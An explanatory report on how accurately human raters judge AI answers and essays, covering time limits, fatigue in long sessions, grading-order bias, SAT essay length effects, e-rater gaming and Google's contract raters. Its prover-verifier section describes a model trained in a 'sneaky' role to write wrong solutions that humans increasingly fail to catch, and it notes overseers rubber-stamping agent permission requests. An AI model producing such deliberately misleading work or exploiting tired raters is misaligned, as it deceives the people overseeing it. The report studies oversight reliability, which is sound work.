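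Raters can judge accurately under a time limit if they can see the deciding evidence at a glance or complete the necessary steps in time. An employer can test this by letting some raters work without a limit and comparing both groups' ratings with gold labels. One rating form may contain some questions that raters can answer well within the limit and others that they can't. A rater can probably tell in 30 seconds whether a chatbot's answer is on topic and clearly written, but not whether its third citation supports the claim attached to it. A single limit for the whole form could therefore reduce the correctness scores to guesses without making the clarity scores any worse.

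### Headlines on second thought

Extra time sometimes helps even when there is nothing to look up. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 1,012 Americans headlines that had appeared on social media, half true and half false, and asked whether each described something that had happened. One group answered once, with no time limit. The other group answered twice, as in Beucler and colleagues' Moses experiment. This group first answered with a memory task and a seven-second limit, then again with neither. Seven seconds was the average time that people in an earlier test took to read a headline.

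On reconsideration, participants believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones, so their sensitivity improved. The usual reading of the regression results suggests that reconsidering cut the odds of believing a false headline by roughly a third. But the seven-second limit on first judgments was always combined with a memory task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of distraction.

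Bago and colleagues designed the study to test whether more time to think makes Democrats and Republicans disagree more. Some psychologists argue that it should, because people use careful thought mainly to defend what they already believe. Participants favoured headlines that suited their party, but extra time did not increase this bias, which was about the same in their first and second answers.

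However, a quick first verdict could make a later one less accurate. In a preliminary test with politically neutral headlines, people who answered once without a time limit distinguished true from false better than people who first answered in a hurry and then reconsidered. The main experiment showed the same pattern for headlines that went against a participant's politics, but not for headlines that fit their politics. Beucler and colleagues saw no such effect with the Moses questions. Still, a rating form that asks for a quick overall impression first may make the detailed check that follows less accurate.

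### Mathematics solutions in 45 seconds

How an answer is written also affects how much a rater can check before time runs out. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this with primary-school arithmetic word problems. Such problems are trivial for the leading models of 2026, but the experiment is still useful because it measured how well people could check AI solutions as training changed how the solutions were written.

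The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still mostly right.

Seventy-five people then judged solutions, about half of them correct, from different stages of training. They had 45 seconds for each, with no scratch paper, calculator or internet access. They were told that they might not have time to read everything and should make their best guess if time ran out. Pay depended on completing the work, and nobody learned whether their verdicts were right. The researchers limited each person to four hours of work to reduce fatigue and learning. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments.

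People could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the model wrote them before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with those it wrote afterwards. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Part of the increase may have come from the choice of problems. Kirchner and colleagues used only problems for which they had both right and wrong solutions, and a more accurate model gets mainly the harder ones wrong. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

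The researchers then tried to train a large AI model, the "prover", to write solutions that were both correct and easy to check. A much smaller model, the "verifier", learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. These had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that old tricks stopped working.

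Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did about as well as they had with the model's original solutions, even though the model now solved more problems. But the model improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch in later rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A wrong solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, getting 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. Its arithmetic is correct, so a rater has to go back to the question to find the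 mistake.

People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The main study gave every rater the same 45 seconds, so it shows how the writing affected judgments under a tight limit, but not how the limit itself affected them. With ten minutes and a pencil, raters might have judged the convoluted solutions as well as the clear ones, if only by solving the problem themselves. Shaw and Nave did vary the time, but this had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice, perhaps because many weren't checking the advice anyway.

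Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem without having to make its solution legible, and training a second to rewrite that solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) takes this approach, using a "translator" model to turn a finished solution into a form that is easier to check. The translation helps a rater only if it preserves the original's mistakes. If the translator corrects a faulty step, the rater will be checking a better argument than the one the first model made.

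## Long sessions, from radar watch to marking student work

A rater who has enough time for each answer may still have hundreds to get through. Psychologists have studied long periods of watching since the Second World War, and they use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detection over time. Most of their experiments used lights, tones and clock hands. The evidence on people who judge written work or pictures for hours comes mainly from two large sets of records, one from a university and one from an online labour market, and it looks rather different from the results of those experiments.

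### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. Although the crews were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines got past them, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

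Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, built a simple stand-in for the radar screen. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step per second. Participants had to report its occasional double steps. Shalev reports 12 of these in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour, or about one in 150.

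Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour of the two-hour watch, then declined more slowly for the rest. When participants took a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions, they recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. In one version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once it came. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that entered a "danger zone" after an hour, and Mackworth warned participants to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. The call may therefore have helped because it interrupted the monotony, regardless of what the message said. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025)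 report that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, though raters seldom get such feedback.

The typical decline in detection is smaller than the famous clock test might lead people to expect. Teichner reviewed 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal (*Predicting Human Performance III*, 1972). He saw almost no pattern when he plotted all the results against time on watch. When he grouped the studies by how well people did at the start, he found that detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35. The losses tended to be larger when people had to follow a moving pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

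Few of the studies had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first half hour as the starting level. Because a best score is partly luck, later scores would tend to be lower even if nobody's attention declined. But many studies reported only averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which would hide a rapid early drop. The 10-point figure is therefore rough.

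### When detection falls fastest

In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, fell during the watch in the vast majority of these conditions. The average fall was 0.71 times the random variation in the scores. Its steepness depended largely on the event rate, which is how often the observer had to inspect something, whether or not it was a signal.

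A faster event rate increased the predicted loss most when observers had to compare a light or sound with one they remembered, from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When the signal was a letter or digit and everything needed to recognise it was in view, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing to about 0.5. A faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss when observers could judge a light or sound without relying on memory, or had to compare a letter or digit with one they remembered.

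Raters usually work more slowly than this. They often spend several minutes on an answer before the next one appears, and an error in the text stays on the screen until they move on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection doesn't decline when the signal remains in view. Similarly, Teichner reports that in an earlier experiment with a sweeping clock hand, people's detection held up much better over the session when the hand paused for 0.6 or 0.8 seconds than when it paused more briefly.

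This is somewhat reassuring for raters, but unlike a lamp that stays lit, a subtle error becomes visible only when the rater looks up the fact or redoes the sum. A tired rater may stop doing that. The symbols in See and colleagues' data were also very simple. In one experiment, people looked for a zero among blurry digits, which is very different from checking an argument.

Complicated tasks don't always produce a steeper decline, either. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though their detection was far from perfect throughout. A rater could likewise perform steadily while missing many errors from the first hour on.

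### Why observers report fewer signals

One explanation of the decrement is that watching uses up a limited capacity for attention faster than the observer can restore it. This would explain why people do worse when events come quickly, leaving little time to rest between them. People also do worse when events come at irregular times, so that they can never safely look away. Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain this way, because it restored performance without giving the participants a proper rest.

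Boredom is another possible explanation. Someone who has watched a pointer for an hour may start thinking about dinner and, for a while, notice nothing, including the signals. The call could have brought that person's attention back to the clock.

The observer may also see the signals as well as before but become more reluctant to report them. Participants often practise with frequent signals before a watch in which signals are rare. As they notice the difference, they may sensibly demand stronger evidence before they respond. Motivation could have a similar effect. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to this growing reluctance rather than to a loss of sensitivity.

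These explanations predict different changes in false alarms. Suppose an observer first detects 80% of signals with a false alarm rate of 5%, and later detects only 60%. The table shows how false alarms should change under each explanation, along with the sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) that a researcher would calculate.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
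| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 14.5% | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Later, with more reluctance to report | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 | 0.99 |
| Later, with attention elsewhere a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.8% | 2.03 | 0.76 |

False alarms generally fall during a watch, which is evidence against a loss of sensitivity alone. Reluctance to report a signal and wandering attention could each explain the pattern, and the last row shows why they are hard to separate. Someone whose mind is elsewhere a quarter of the time appears less sensitive and more reluctant, even though their sensitivity and reluctance are unchanged while they are watching. The apparent 18% drop in d′ is close to the roughly 20% that Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reported in 1977 for experiments that had found a significant drop.

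Researchers have disagreed about whether sensitivity falls during long sessions since they began to calculate it in the early 1960s. Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and asked them to say how sure they were that each was a brighter one. They found no fall in sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor repeatedly found a fall when people watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each with a remembered standard. In his experiment with sounds, hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only in the condition with both features.

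See and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of sensitivity is much more widespread than Parasuraman thought. But many experiments produce too few false alarms to distinguish this loss from a growing reluctance to respond. Skinner and Giesbrecht consider this a major limitation of the research. The evidence that observers become more reluctant, or at least respond less, is therefore stronger than the evidence that they see less well.

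Wandering attention, like reluctance, would make raters more lenient if they approve an answer whenever nothing seems wrong. When raters compare two answers, wandering attention would push their accuracy towards 50%.

### When errors are rare

The experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed showed that observers can miss rare signals even at the start of a session. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

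Rarity has a similar effect during a long watch. In a 1960s experiment described in Klein and Feltmate's history, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people detected a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity didn't change as the task went on.

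A long session and a low error rate can therefore make each other's effects worse. If the AI model improves and makes fewer errors, raters may miss a larger share of those that remain.

According to the National Academies chapter, several studies found that people who first practised with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who practised with rare ones, whether the signals in the test were frequent or rare. Employers could try training raters on batches with many errors, but they would also have to measure false alarms, because the training might just make raters more likely to flag correct work as wrong.

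### Marking from A to Z

Canvas, a system that many universities use for coursework, shows students' work to graders in alphabetical order of surname unless they change the setting. A grader who follows this order always reaches the Andersons early and the Zhus late. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) of the University of Michigan used this default to study how a submission's place in the grading order affects its mark. They started with about 30 million human-graded submissions from 2014 to 2022, then removed attendance marks, pass-or-fail tasks and work that graders had marked in under five seconds on average.

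For the main comparison, they used about 4.4 million submissions in piles of 5 to 60 per grader. They adjusted for students' previous grades, background and time of submission, among other things. The table shows how far marks fell below those of the first ten papers, in standard deviations of each assignment's marks. The right-hand column covers piles that graders marked in an order unrelated to surnames.

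| Place in the pile | All piles | Order unrelated to surname |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile, if marks follow a bell curve. Pei and colleagues still found a drop of 0.18 at the end of the pile when they left out the last tenth of submissions to arrive, in case late work was worse. Graders also wrote more negative and less polite comments on papers they marked later, even when the analysis adjusted for the mark.

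Grading in alphabetical order turns this into an advantage for students with certain surnames. About 5% of graders work from Z to A, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), and the advantage is reversed when they grade. This is good evidence that the order causes the difference, since students' names and abilities don't depend on where the grader starts.

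The size of the surname effect is less clear. The university's article gives a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between students at the two ends of the alphabet. In the paper's text, students with names from U to Z lose about 0.15 standard deviations, but its chart shows effects of only about 0.02 in either direction. The smaller figure is probably right, because many piles are short and some graders use another order, so students with late surnames aren't always at the bottom. Combining the paper's figures for each group's position in the pile with the losses in the table gives an expected gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between the A–E and U–Z groups, which matches the chart.

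Lower marks could mean that the graders were tired, had become better at spotting mistakes, or had raised their standards after reading some excellent papers. Pei and colleagues therefore looked at complaints. After adjusting for the mark itself, they found that students whose papers were graded 51st to 60th were more likely to query the mark or ask for a new one than students whose papers were in the first ten, by about 3 in every 1,000 submissions. The researchers take this as a sign that grading had become less accurate.

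This evidence may be flawed because Pei and colleagues ordered the papers by the last time the grader changed the mark. If a grader raised a mark after a complaint, the paper would move to the end of the order, which would by itself make complaints look more common among late papers. The comparison by surname avoids this problem, but the differences there are only a few complaints per 10,000 submissions. Complaints are also a one-sided measure, since few students report mistakes that a grader overlooked.

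The Canvas graders gave lower marks to later papers, whereas graders who missed more errors as they went along would, other things being equal, give higher ones. They may have become both harsher and less careful, but nobody can calculate their detection and false alarm rates without a gold label for each paper. The records also show a paper's place in the pile but not how long the grader had worked without a break. Pei told the university that he and his colleagues suspected fatigue was a major factor, and their paper says that establishing the cause will take laboratory experiments.

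Pei got part of the idea from data labelling for AI, which he described as similarly long and tedious but done in random order. Random order is fairer because nobody is always last, but it doesn't improve the last judgments in a session. An AI developer who trains on those judgments still gets any errors caused by their being made late.

### Months on the same task

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people who do the same small task for months get worse at it, as they should if long stretches of work wore raters down permanently. It used records from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some workers had described parts of images, some had written questions and answers about images, and others had judged whether such questions and answers were correct. The study looked at workers who had completed at least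 100 batches of a task, which takes five to seven hours.

The workers' accuracy hardly changed. Those who described images were 97.9% correct at the start and 96.6% at the end, and those who wrote questions and answers went from 88.4% to 87.5%. The workers who judged questions and answers, whose job was closest to a rater's, agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, while their time per judgment fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.4. Only about 7% of the workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions fell into a routine of writing generic phrases that fit almost any picture.

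However, "start" and "end" here refer to a worker's whole time on the task, which could be months, so a worker who was careful every morning and careless every evening would look steady. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which Hata and colleagues suggest as a reason for the lack of fatigue. Mackworth's participants and the radar operators could not, and neither can a rater who has to finish a shift.

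Self-selection probably explains some of the stability as well. Only about a quarter of the workers who described images, and about 5% of those who judged questions and answers, reached 100 batches. People who found the work exhausting, or who did it badly and feared rejection, may have left long before then.

A second experiment by Hata and colleagues shows this kind of departure directly. They gave 1,134 workers batches of 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase, such as "the zebras have stripes", described part of an image. Each batch contained three test questions with known answers. The researchers rejected work from some workers if their score on recent test questions was below 96%, and from others if it was below 70%. Half of the workers in each group could see their score and the limit.

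Workers didn't adjust their accuracy to the minimum required. Those who could see that they needed 70% averaged 93.6%, while those who could see that they needed 96% averaged 95.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But 200 of the 267 workers who could see the higher minimum stopped working once they fell below it. Almost everyone with the lower minimum carried on after falling below it, and many then improved. An employer who looked only at the people still working under the higher minimum would therefore see a steadier and slightly better workforce, although hardly anyone had become more careful.

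This is also evidence against one version of satisficing, in which people work out the minimum acceptable quality and do no more. But most of these questions were easy, and workers may not save much time by being careless when a judgment takes a few seconds. The false test items were also obvious. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers who catch these may still miss a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

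Accuracy seems to depend more on who does the work than on how long they have been doing it. Hata and colleagues studied people who wrote at least 200 batches of questions and answers, and used each person's first five batches to predict their accuracy in the last tenth of their work. The predictions had an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average.

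### Hours of checking AI

Hardly anyone has measured how the detection rate changes during a session of checking AI answers. Kirchner and colleagues' four-hour limit on judging mathematics solutions was a precaution and doesn't show how well raters would have done in a fifth hour. The older research doesn't give a clear prediction either. Raters can usually work at their own pace with the text in front of them, which should help. But errors may be rare, feedback is scarce, and skipping a check saves more effort as the rater gets tired.

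The same gap exists for people who supervise AI agents, which do tasks such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and the user approves or refuses. A user who approves nearly every request by the end of the day may have fallen into a habit of clicking "yes", or nearly all the requests may have been reasonable. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the user may have learned which requests are safe. The time spent on each request is also inconclusive, since Hata and colleagues' workers sped up by a quarter without becoming less accurate.

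An employer could test whether its own raters catch fewer errors as the hours pass by planting the same errors early in some people's sessions and late in others'. It could also plant sound answers that look suspicious in the same way, and how often raters wrongly flag them early and late would help explain any decline. For people overseeing agents, the planted items would be harmless requests that a careful user should refuse.

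## The SAT essay and the effect of length on scores

Raters with many essays to score and little time may use length as a guide to quality, since they can see it before they start reading. Critics accused SAT raters of doing this soon after the College Board added an essay to the test, which is used for American college admissions, in March 2005. Longer essays did score higher, but good writers may also write more in the time allowed, and researchers are still trying to separate the two explanations.

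### How raters scored the essay

Students had 25 minutes to argue for a point of view on a broad question. Two trained raters each gave the essay a single "holistic" score for its overall quality, from 1 to 6, with 0 for a blank or off-topic paper. The two scores added up to a total between 2 and 12. If the raters differed by more than a point, an expert decided the score.

According to *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005), the College Board told raters to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. The average essay had about 290 words, so a rater had time to read all of it but could check very little.

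The official guide told raters not to penalize factual errors: "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." A student could date the American Revolution to 1842 without losing marks. In one sample essay that received a perfect 6, the student wrote that two shots were fired at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The bombardment, which began the Civil War, actually took place in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shots and shells. College Board officials told Winerip they didn't want students to get stuck trying to remember a date, because anxious students write badly.

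The College Board told raters not to penalize factual errors, so under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, catching one had no value. A high score for an essay full of errors is therefore not evidence that the raters missed them. WORLD's *Writes of passage* describes an 18-year-old who scored 5 out of 6 with an essay that blamed America's economic ruin before the New Deal on competition with Russia. Both raters may have noticed the error and ignored it as instructed.

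### Perelman's 54 essays

The student's coach was Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was the essay's best-known critic. In Connecticut Public's *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay* (2005), he recalled realising that he could score sample essays before reading them. He then counted the words in all 54 graded samples the College Board had published, including 15 in a book for schools, 23 on a website and 16 used to train raters.

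The shortest sample essays, at about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, at about 400, scored 6. Perelman told Winerip that anyone who graded the samples by length alone would be "right over 90 percent of the time". When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman correctly guessed its score from its shape.

A student in Oregon told Salon (2005) that she and her friends had learned of the finding on their way to the May test and "all tried to write as much as possible".

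Published samples, however, are a poor guide to ordinary scoring. The College Board chose them to show what each score looks like, so very weak and very strong essays were probably much more common among them than among SAT essays as a whole. Including more of these extremes makes the correlation between length and score look stronger, even if raters treat length the same way. The officials also admitted that raters rewarded some good short essays and that the College Board had failed to publish any.

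### The College Board's larger study

Three College Board researchers, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, then examined 2,820 essays from the first three test dates. Their paper, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, reports a correlation of 0.62 between the number of words and the total score, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the unrounded correlation shows that length can account for 39% of the variation in scores.

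That share comes from comparing two sets of guesses. Guessing the average score of 7.1 for every essay would typically be off by about 1.74 points. Adjusting each guess for the essay's length, by adding about 1.3 points per extra 100 words, would reduce the typical error to 1.36. Variance is the square of this typical error, so it falls from 3.03 to 1.85, or by 39%. The remaining 61% comes from everything else, including differences in quality and the raters' inconsistency.

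Length therefore predicted scores strongly but far from completely. A correlation of 0.9 would have accounted for 81% of the variance. One essay of 220 words scored 11 out of 12, and another of 329 words got full marks. The College Board had a stake in this result, but it fits earlier research, in which correlations averaged in the 0.60s. It also fits an amateur survey by Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old in New York, who collected line counts and scores for 115 essays from fellow students (UPI, 2010). He put the probability of such a strong relationship arising by chance at 10⁻¹⁸, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 for 115 essays.

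Kobrin and colleagues also looked at whether the essay reached the second page. Essays that did averaged 7.4, and those that didn't averaged 5.3. Word count explained most of this gap, but among essays with equal word counts, those that reached the second page still scored 0.7 points higher. Large handwriting shouldn't earn marks, so this looks like evidence that raters responded to how long an essay looked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because temporary staff counted the words by hand, and when a second person recounted a sample, 6% of the counts differed by more than 50 words. Some essays that reached the second page may have had more words than recorded, which could explain part of the 0.7-point difference.

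### Better writers or biased raters

The College Board researchers argued that it takes a certain number of words to develop a point of view, so raters should give some credit for length. A fluent writer will also produce more in 25 minutes than a struggling one. If these were the only reasons for the correlation, raters who never noticed length would still give longer essays higher scores.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write, and professional raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's proficiency from their English grade, reading and listening tests, and confidence in their own writing. More proficient students tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36.

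Proficiency and background factors such as gender and country explained 38% of the variance in scores. Adding length raised this to 62%. In the analysis without proficiency, an essay one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.59 standard deviations higher. Including proficiency reduced this to 0.41. So the students' measured ability accounts for about 30% of the effect of length, and bias could account for at most the other 70%. The true share is probably smaller, because a student's grade and listening skills don't fully capture how well they wrote that day, and some of the longer essays must have been better in ways these measures missed.

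The same researchers then tried to hold quality constant. They chose 45 of the essays, with equal numbers of short, medium and long ones at each of three expert scores. Eighty-four trainee teachers, who had never rated such essays, each scored nine of them on the experts' scale. The table shows the average scores they gave.

| Experts' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
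| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave long essays lower scores than short ones, by 0.41 points on average. This could be because the trainees were biased against length or because the experts were biased towards it. If experts give extra marks for length, a long essay that they scored 3 must be weaker in other respects than a short essay with the same score, and an unbiased rater would mark it lower. Among equally proficient students, the experts gave about 0.36 points more for every extra 100 words. If all of that was bias, and the long essays were about 100 words longer than the short ones, trainees who ignored length would have scored the long essays about 0.36 points lower, which is close to the observed gap.

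Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that novices were less biased than trained professionals, and think the professionals were at least partly right to consider length. The pattern in the table gives them some support. The trainees' penalty fell mainly on the weakest essays, where more words may have meant more mistakes in English. A general bias among the experts should have produced a similar gap at every level. But the argument from expertise is weak, because two earlier studies they cite found that experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did.

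Researchers can't measure bias in the experts' scores if they use those same scores to define quality. Kobrin and colleagues suggested a cleaner test, in which raters score essays that share a topic and examples and differ only in length. Someone would still have to decide whether the extra words add anything. Two experiments on teachers' grading did vary length, one along with spelling errors and the other along with handwriting, and in both, teachers gave longer texts higher grades. These results make some bias likely, but they don't show how much of the SAT's 39% that bias explains.

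### Software trained on human scores

Testing companies have used software to score essays for decades. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, developed one such program, e-rater. Its developers measure features of many essays that people have already scored, then find the combination of features that best predicts those scores. A reward model learns from human ratings in much the same way.

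Several of e-rater's features depend on length. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports that e-rater judges organisation by the number of sections in an essay and development by their average length. Multiplying the two gives the essay's total length, so rewarding both also rewards word count. E-rater judges vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words.

Unsurprisingly, software built to imitate human raters also gives weight to length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a model that explained 53% of the variance in human scores using only the word count and its square. They also cite evidence that standard versions of e-rater gave length even more weight than people did.

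In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) described ETS's e-rater program to writing experts and others and invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Twenty-seven people produced 63 essays, which both e-rater and two trained raters scored from 1 to 6. The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and they were right about 26. They were right about only 10 of the 24 they expected it to score too low. The most successful tactic was to repeat paragraphs several times. The two human raters were within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater and a human rater were that close on about 65%.

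These writers were trying to fool the program, so the figures overstate its errors on ordinary essays. ETS also learned from their attempts. *Stumping e-rater* (2014), a later summary by the same researchers, says that newer versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters.

Also in 2014, Perelman and three students, including Milo Beckman, by then at Harvard, built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-sounding nonsense. One typical sentence reads: "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them. All received at least a 4, and 16 got the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman had reached that length by shuffling together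 the paragraphs of two shorter essays on the same keywords.

No human rater who read such an essay would give it a 6. The software had learned which features accompany good essays, and BABEL generated nonsense that had those features. But every submission was also full of rare words, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Isolating it would require scoring the same nonsense at several lengths.

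ETS researchers later developed a filter that detects essays produced by the BABEL generator. Perelman objects that no student could use the generator in an exam room, and that the filter won't catch a student who has learned to pad an essay and memorise rare words. He also points out that e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores.

On the real GRE, ETS used e-rater to check a single human rater's score, and called in a second person if the two scores differed by more than half a point. This should catch gibberish and many careless scores. It's much less likely to catch a human preference for length, because e-rater has also learned to give longer essays higher scores, and it won't catch wrong facts. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, argues that computers appear to score as well as people only because testing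 companies train people to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge accuracy.

### Language models as raters

In 2016, the College Board made the SAT essay optional and changed the task to a 50-minute analysis of a passage. It dropped the essay in 2021, except in some states that give the SAT during the school day. Teachers still mark essays, though, and some language models can now score a thousand for less than a dollar. Unlike e-rater, a general-purpose model can score an essay from written instructions without first training on scored examples.

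Language models seem to give length less weight than people do when scoring essays. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, score 1,000 essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 16. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for human raters but only 0.42 for the median model, and no model exceeded 0.51. Squaring the correlations shows that length accounts for 53% of the variation in the human ranking and 18% in the median model's. On a scale of 1 to 6, the median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point higher than people did and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower. By contrast, researchers have found that language models prefer long answers when judging chatbots.

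Part of the difference may come from the models' narrower range of scores. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human raters, and tightly bunched scores tend to correlate less with everything. The finding may also not apply to the strongest commercial models, which scored only 50 of the essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, likewise found that open-weight models' holistic scores followed length less closely than human scores did. But their essays came from the same collection, so the confirmation is only partly independent. On another set of essays, with separate scores for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, the models' scores were slightly more sensitive to length than human scores were.

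Other surface features can sway language models. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models consistently marked essays down for informal language and for phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The models didn't show the same severe bias in mathematics and programming, where they could recognise a correct solution however the student worded it.

Rangel and Davalos also tried predicting the human scores from length alone, using 100 scored essays to work out which lengths went with which scores. These predictions agreed with the human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best open-weight model. Combining length with the scores of the three best models raised agreement to 0.76, about the same as the 0.75 between two human raters.

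A school that chose its software by agreement with human raters would therefore choose the version that counts words. That version is better if the raters were right to reward length, but otherwise it has copied their bias, and a school can't tell which from the agreement figure. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result matters to the student. They recommend publishing each automated system's agreement with raters alongside the agreement achieved by length alone, so that schools can see how much the system adds.

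## Google's contract raters

The College Board could tell SAT raters to overlook wrong facts because the essay tested writing, but people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a state law need correct facts. Google has relied partly on contract raters to judge answers from Bard, the chatbot it launched in 2023, and later from Bard's successor, Gemini. Outsourcing firms such as Appen and GlobalLogic employ these raters. Google doesn't publish their number, but an estimate in The Nation (2025) puts its AI contractors at as many as 12,000. Most of what outsiders know about their time limits, pay and instructions comes from leaked documents, press interviews and the raters' union.

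### Three minutes to audit an answer

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg article published that July, drew on internal documents and interviews with six Google contract workers. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. The workers compared pairs of answers and judged whether each was helpful, specific, up to date and coherent. They sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, and they had no particular expertise in the subjects, which ranged from drug doses to state laws.

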